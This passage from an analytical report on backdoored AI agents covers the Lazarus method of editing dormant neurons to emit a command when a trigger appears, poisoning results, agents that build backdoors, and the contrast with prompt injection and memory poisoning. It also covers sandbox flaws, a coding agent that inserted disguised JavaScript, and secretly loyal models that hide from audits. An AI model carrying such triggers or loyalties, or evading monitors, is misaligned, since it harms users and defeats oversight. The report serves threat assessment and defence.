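where aₙ(h) is how strongly the neuron responds to h, and wₙ is a fixed list of numbers that makes some next words more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely affects the model's predictions on normal text. Lazarus gives a few dormant neurons in the last layer new weights, so that aₙ(h) stays close to zero on ordinary text but becomes large when the trigger is present. Each one then pushes the model to write one token of the command. A command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

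Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last such layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. They used 23 recorded sessions to adjust the new weights. The model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger, and never in the recorded sessions without it. The method was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393.

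The command in these tests only printed a harmless marker. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the rates measure how often a model writes the command, not how often a whole attack succeeds. One of the researchers posted a fuller demonstration, in which an altered Nemotron model repaired a web server normally for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model downloaded and ran a remote script with full administrator rights inside the test container.

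| Experiment | Model | What the researchers changed | Success with the trigger | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 125 poisoned examples among 625 | 50 of 50 | Correct tool in 50 of 50 tests |
| *Silent Sabotage* | Mistral 7B | 2% of the training examples | Almost 100% | Average score of 22, against 43 for a clean agent |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Seven neurons, using 23 sessions | 98.8% | No commands in recorded sessions without the trigger |
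| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Six neurons, using 2,393 sessions | 83.7% | Pass rate of 42% on agent tasks, against 47% before |

The drop in the last row could easily be chance. The Hacker News gives exact rates of 46.59% and 42.05% for this benchmark, which match 41 and 37 passes out of 88 tasks, a difference of four tasks.

Accidental commands could be a bigger problem for an attacker. In one setup where the Nemotron model wrote freely instead of continuing recorded sessions, it produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would see an unexplained command in about 1.4 of them.

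As with PoisonGPT, anyone with a clean original can find the edit quickly, because Lazarus changes a few weights a lot. An AI agent also built the researchers a detector that works without the original. It caught 91.4% of altered models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. It raises too many false alarms to scan a whole hub, but it could help a company that has reason to suspect one model. The researchers tested it on their own kind of edit, and a backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning would not leave the same pattern.

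### AI agents can also make backdoors

Zeng and colleagues say that an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the idea behind Lazarus in February 2026. By November, agents could carry out every step of building a backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) asked agents running newer Claude models to backdoor models that interpret images. The agents inspected the weights, edited them without any training and designed a trigger too faint for a person to see. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time in content moderation and 78% to 100% of the time in reading text in images.

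This means an attacker needs much less skill than before. That makes little difference to a criminal who uploads a model and hopes people will use it, since making the backdoor was already the easy part. It matters more for an intruder or employee who has brief access to someone else's weights and may know nothing about machine learning.

### Why not use prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attacker's strongest alternative to backdooring an agent, because it can make an unaltered model run a harmful command. The attacker does not need to train a model or get the victim to switch from a trusted one.

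Several demonstrations support this argument. Quesma's *The security paradox of local LLMs* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b complied 95% of the time when prompted to write a web server with a hidden "easter egg" that actually let an outsider run commands on the server. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working exploit against Claude Code and Codex as they used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for software vulnerabilities.

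Prompt injection can have a delayed effect. *Hidden in Memory* studies assistants that keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. A malicious document or web page gets the assistant to save a false note, which can then influence several later conversations, long after the user has closed the page.

The usual reply is that a backdoor needs no hostile text at the moment of use. Zeng and colleagues note that a defender who controls what an agent reads can try to filter out injected instructions. If a backdoor's trigger is the name of a company's own database, such a filter would find nothing, because the name contains no instruction. Even a planted memory is text that someone can read and delete, unlike a behaviour stored in the weights.

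That reply is convincing when the trigger occurs naturally in the victim's work, but much weaker when the attacker has to deliver it. Hu and colleagues' string of punctuation marks, for example, had to reach the agent through a web page or a message, just as an injected instruction would. An attacker who can already get text in front of an agent gains from a backdoor only if the agent would refuse a plain instruction or a filter would remove it. If developers make models much better at refusing injected instructions, backdoors will become relatively more attractive.

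Both methods work well in tests, but the published rates don't show which works better. Quesma's 95% and Lazarus's 98.8% come from different models and tasks, and neither includes the chance of reaching a victim. A fair comparison would test both on the same agents with the same defences and count how often each gave the attacker something useful.

### What an agent's logs would show

A backdoored agent that steals passwords has to run a command, open files and contact an outside server, and ordinary security software can record all three.

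If the victim has kept the full text that the agent read, an investigator could tell a backdoor from prompt injection by running that text many times through both the suspect model and a clean copy. If only the suspect model kept producing the command, the cause would have to be in its weights. If both did, prompt injection would be more likely.

But a script can send a password away within a second, long before anyone reads the log, and reading it afterward doesn't undo the theft. A log of commands also wouldn't expose a payload that consists of bad work, such as a security hole in code that the agent was supposed to write anyway.

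None of the experiments above measured how often a security team would notice the payload. Several used commands that download a script and run it immediately, which many security products treat as suspicious. The experiments may therefore overstate what an attacker could do undetected at a well-monitored company, though many people who run agents at home have no monitoring.

### Permissions and isolation

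To steal a password, a backdoored agent needs to be able to read it and to send it somewhere. Taking away either ability stops the theft, whatever made the agent attempt it. Pogorelec lists Microsoft's advice, which follows this logic:

- Give the agent only the permissions it needs for its task.
- Run the code it writes in an isolated environment, or sandbox.
- Restrict its outgoing network traffic.
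- Require a person to approve actions with serious consequences, such as running commands or changing permissions.

These measures have an advantage over scanning weights because they don't depend on finding the trigger. They also protect against prompt injection and accidental errors by the model, so an organisation would have good reason to adopt them even if nobody ever used a backdoored model in an attack.

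Limits on an agent's internet access can fail if they are poorly configured. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* described a flaw in the isolation around OpenAI's cloud version of Codex. Users could limit the agent to a preset list of websites that programmers commonly need, but some of those domains allowed outsiders to set up their own servers. An attacker could therefore control an agent that seemed to be cut off from the rest of the internet. The researcher reported this to OpenAI, which closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day.

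Isolation also can't protect what is inside the sandbox or what leaves it with permission. If a developer puts a cloud password in the container so that the agent can do its job, a backdoored agent can read it. If a company installs code the agent wrote on its own servers, any flaw in that code ends up there too. Only a review of the code would catch such a flaw. Mada's experiment suggests why that review matters, since the altered models still fixed the original fault every time.

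Many agents lack even the basic restrictions. According to Zeng and colleagues, two widely used open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, give the model access to the command line, the network and the user's credentials by default. This is good evidence about the default settings, but it doesn't show how many users keep them. None of these experiments tested how much damage each restriction would prevent, so the case for limiting permissions rests on the fact that an agent can't use access it doesn't have.

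### Attacks on agents outside the laboratory

No agent is publicly known to have been compromised through its weights outside a test. Microsoft said in November that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Among the hostile releases, the timdedid templates came closest to such a compromise.

Attackers have instead targeted the software around the model. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents appeared on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. They stole keys for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automated build service as soon as Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an add-on for the Cursor coding tool. The add-on used Claude Code's name and gave the attacker lasting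 remote access through an ordinary software backdoor. Both attacks gained the kind of access that a backdoored agent would give, without altering a model or waiting for a trigger.

Prompt injection may have reached real users on a larger scale. A short item in FeedBagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* says that instructions hidden in the title of a GitHub issue led to a malicious software package and about 4,000 compromised developer machines. FeedBagel is a news aggregator, so its summary is weak evidence for the exact number.

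One case from May 2026 looks more like a backdoor. A Codex user reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had inserted the same disguised JavaScript into three files in two separate projects during one session. *When the Model Turns Hostile* (2026) calls it the most concrete public example of a coding agent writing malicious code unprompted. But it is a single user's report, and nobody has identified a trigger or shown that anyone altered the model. Identical code in several files could also mean the agent copied it from something it read, such as an infected package or a file already on the computer. To distinguish a backdoor from copying, an investigator would need to give the model the complete record of the session on a clean machine and see whether it produced the same code again.

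## Who thinks the threat is overrated or underrated, and why?

People who build AI systems for businesses have mostly worried more about ordinary hacking than about attacks on their models, and some security researchers agree with them. Those who call the threat underrated are mostly policy researchers, who fear that a government or an insider could corrupt one model that millions of people rely on. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different attackers in mind.

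### What practitioners report

In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but their main concern was still conventional security. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

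The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning and four chose a backdoored model. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, yet Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of that attack and of a backdoored model, so the wording may have affected the answers. The researchers suspect that many chose poisoning partly because they remembered Tay.

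*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, asked 139 practitioners about real incidents. Of the practitioners, 17.3% said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five cases involved misleading inputs, and two of those may have been accidents. The remaining two cases involved poisoning. In one of these, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

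Nobody in the survey described a secret trigger, though nine replies were blank or too vague to classify. Most of the other replies described data breaches, cryptocurrency miners and similar problems. Even if every reply had been clear, finding no backdoors among 139 people would be consistent with about 2% of practitioners having seen one. The survey also couldn't count backdoors that nobody had noticed.

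About 17% of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. These answers are a rough guide at best. As a check, the researchers included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

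People at security companies rated backdoors as more relevant than other participants did. They may understand the threat better, or their work may lead them to overestimate it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also found more concern among people with a security background, but it surveyed only 12 professionals. After a standard correction for the study's six statistical comparisons, neither the result for security education (p = 0.017) nor the one for security work (p = 0.035) would be statistically significant. The study is also too small to show whether opinion has changed since AI agents became common.

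### The case that researchers exaggerate

The best-known criticism is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Many published attacks depend on gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would change the model's answer. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics, which is why companies haven't prioritised defences against the published attacks.

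Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They then got data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages for which its phishing detector had given uncertain results in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

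They also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries made to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first.

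This is good evidence about attackers who try to fool a model that hasn't been tampered with. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because an investigator can't spot a backdoor in a model's weights as readily as they can open a phishing page and see the trick. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge they can't prove that real attackers never use gradients.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested the assumptions of backdoor research more directly. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers they took from an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. They then surveyed 271 practitioners about their own systems. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said outsiders could also submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker may need to do to deliver the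 trigger.

In the same survey, however, almost half of the participants (48.1%) said they fine-tuned models from third parties. An attacker would not need access to the company's own data to backdoor one of those models.

### Does the criticism still hold for open-weight language models?

The objection about access mostly fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and calculate its gradients on their own computer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the objection for software that detects network intrusions, pointing out that a real attacker can't see inside such a detector and that outsiders aren't meant to query it.

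Someone who publishes an altered copy of a model also controls all the data used to alter it, so they can easily poison a large share. About a third of the examples were poisoned in AISLE's main experiment, and a fifth in ProjectDiscovery's. An outsider tampering with a company's dataset is unlikely to reach those shares, but may not need to, at least for a backdoor as simple as the gibberish one that Souly and colleagues tested.

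The objection about the effort an attack takes is still a good one, because most backdoor experiments leave out the work of persuading anyone to use the model. The attackers caught on model hubs also chose simple tactics, as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict.

### The case that one corrupted model could be a disaster

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine an attack in late 2028, when a few AI agents write nearly all new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese spies steal employees' passwords at an AI developer and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. The developer's next model writes subtle, exploitable flaws, but only in American software. Nine months pass before anyone finds out, and by then banks, defence contractors and government agencies have installed the code.

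The scenario relies on concentration. A conventional software backdoor compromises one product, whereas a backdoored coding model could compromise everything its users write. Even a very unlikely attack might then deserve attention. As an illustration, suppose that it would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

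Even if the estimate is right, the chance of a decade without such an attack is about 99%, so the lack of incidents so far is weak evidence either way. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be only $10 million a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these two figures.

The scenario also requires the poison to do more than experiments have shown it can, since Hu and colleagues' poison taught a model only one fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a trigger as broad as "American software" might fire so often that the developer would notice. They suggest that spies could instead use a secret phrase, which insiders would place in the target's files. But an intelligence service with an insider at the target might not need a backdoored model.

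Banerjee and Aarne also state that such attacks are "already happening in the wild". Their example is the reported DeepSeek jailbreak, which they attribute to Pliny. The evidence for it is thin, and they call Pliny a security researcher, so it is at most a public demonstration rather than a hostile attack.

They agree with the sceptics about criminals. They leave financially motivated groups off their list of main suspects because ransomware and data theft make more money for less effort. They consider governments the most likely attackers.

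### Secret loyalties

An even more serious concern is that someone could train a powerful AI to work secretly for them. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, described this danger in a 2025 report on how AI could help a small group seize power. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. To fit the definition, someone must have given the model this tendency deliberately.

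Only some secret loyalties would be backdoors. One model might act on its loyalty only when given a password, and then take one fixed action. Another might act on its loyalty all the time and choose its own actions, as a human spy does. The second has no trigger, so it falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor.

The argument that secret loyalties could cause a catastrophe has four main premises:

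1. An insider or a foreign government can train the intended loyalty into a leading model.
2. The loyalty survives any training that follows.
3. The model hides it from the developer's tests and monitoring.
4. The model is capable enough, and has enough access, to give its principal real power.

Some evidence supports the first premise. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with narrow secret loyalties. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), notes that these loyalties worked as intended and did not affect other behaviour. But in the discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, one commenter argues that teaching a model a goal may take far more data than teaching it to respond to a trigger. If so, the small amount of data needed for a simple backdoor would be a poor guide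 to the amount needed for a broad loyalty.

The second premise is uncertain because later training has erased some backdoors and left others intact. Banerjee thinks an attacker might have to train the model to resist changes to its values, or add the loyalty at the end of training. But developers keep updating their models after release, so training may have no real end.

The fourth premise depends on how capable AI becomes. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, says the danger begins when AI is about as good at AI research as a human expert. A disloyal model could then help train its successors and pass its disloyalty on to them.

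The third premise, concealment, looks weakest because a developer can examine a model's weights, training data and written reasoning as well as its answers. Banerjee also calls this premise "the least certain". Tests that examine only the answers are already inadequate, however. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can train open-weight models with secret loyalties that evade such tests.

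A loyalty that operates all the time also gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose each disloyal act has a 0.1% chance of exposing the model, independently of the others. The chance of staying hidden is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 1,000 acts, and

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005% after 10,000.

Banerjee expects a clever model to behave well until a few acts would be enough, which could improve its odds.

Banerjee lists several advantages for defenders, but some may fail when they matter most. A developer can watch for employees who ask an AI to install a loyalty, but senior executives, who worry Banerjee most, could bypass that monitoring. Models from different companies can check one another's work, though this helps less if one company pulls far ahead, which Banerjee thinks will probably happen. The small number of plausible principals is a more convincing advantage. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority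 ones, so auditors could test a model for loyalty to each.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows a model can favour a particular person, but it is weak evidence of a secret loyalty unless someone trained the behaviour into the model and meant to hide it.

There is no good estimate of how likely any of this is. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, gives Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. That estimate is a personal judgement about quickly changing technology, and it covers three routes to a coup, only one of which is secret loyalties.

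### Whose interests are at stake?

Several of the security firms that demonstrated backdoors also sold products to prevent them, but vendors don't all benefit from the same fears. Apruzzese and colleagues included employees of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, and Norton, which is best known for antivirus software. Robust Intelligence stood to gain from more fear of attacks on AI, so its employee's scepticism deserves some extra weight. Norton could gain if customers kept worrying about ordinary malware.

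Practitioners have a reason to play down the threat, because taking it seriously would mean more work and expense. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. But the same survey included a case of sabotage by data labellers, so keeping outsiders away from the data doesn't fully remove the risk.

IARPA, which called the threat "real", had a research programme to justify. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to start new programmes, at agencies such as IARPA and DARPA, that would fund work in their own field. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* calls the problem important, tractable and neglected, as one would expect from a group that chose to focus on it. The people making this case also know one another's work well, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent researchers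 would. Banerjee's post, for instance, thanks Davidson and Joe Kwon for their comments.

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit if customers distrust free ones. Microsoft, which sells both AI services and security products, demonstrated Lazarus on other companies' open-weight models, but researchers need the weights to run such experiments, which could also explain the choice. Customers have reason to doubt any suggestion that closed models avoid the problem, because a closed model can have a backdoor too and its customers can't inspect the weights.

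### What the disagreement is about

The table separates the events that people have in mind when they call the threat overrated or underrated.

| Event | How likely? | How serious? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal backdoors a public model for profit | Banerjee and Aarne think criminals have better options, and Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost points the same way | Usually limited to the people who adopt the model |
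| An outsider backdoors a company's model through its training data | Grosse and colleagues find few companies that give outsiders direct access, though many use public data | Depends on what the company uses the model for |
| A government backdoors a widely used coding model | Banerjee and Aarne take this seriously; the surveys and Apruzzese and colleagues give no estimate | Potentially enormous |
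| An insider gives a leading model a secret loyalty | Forethought and Banerjee expect the danger to grow as AI improves | Potentially catastrophic, but only with very capable AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these threats as one. The word "attack" causes similar confusion in the surveys. A reporter could cite the 17.3% in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 results who had experienced a circumvention to suggest that attacks on AI are common, or the lack of any secret trigger to suggest that backdoors don't exist.

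People disagree less about how much harm a backdoor could do than about how likely one is. A sceptic can accept that a backdoor in a dominant coding model would be disastrous and still think that nobody will manage to plant one. The main exception is secret loyalties, where the predicted harm depends on how powerful AI becomes and how much control people give it.

The remaining dispute is about likelihood, especially whether a government or an insider could corrupt a leading model and keep it secret. Most practitioners don't work at the few companies that build such models, so their experience is weak evidence on this question. Scans of model hubs are also weak evidence, because this kind of attack would arrive in an official release.
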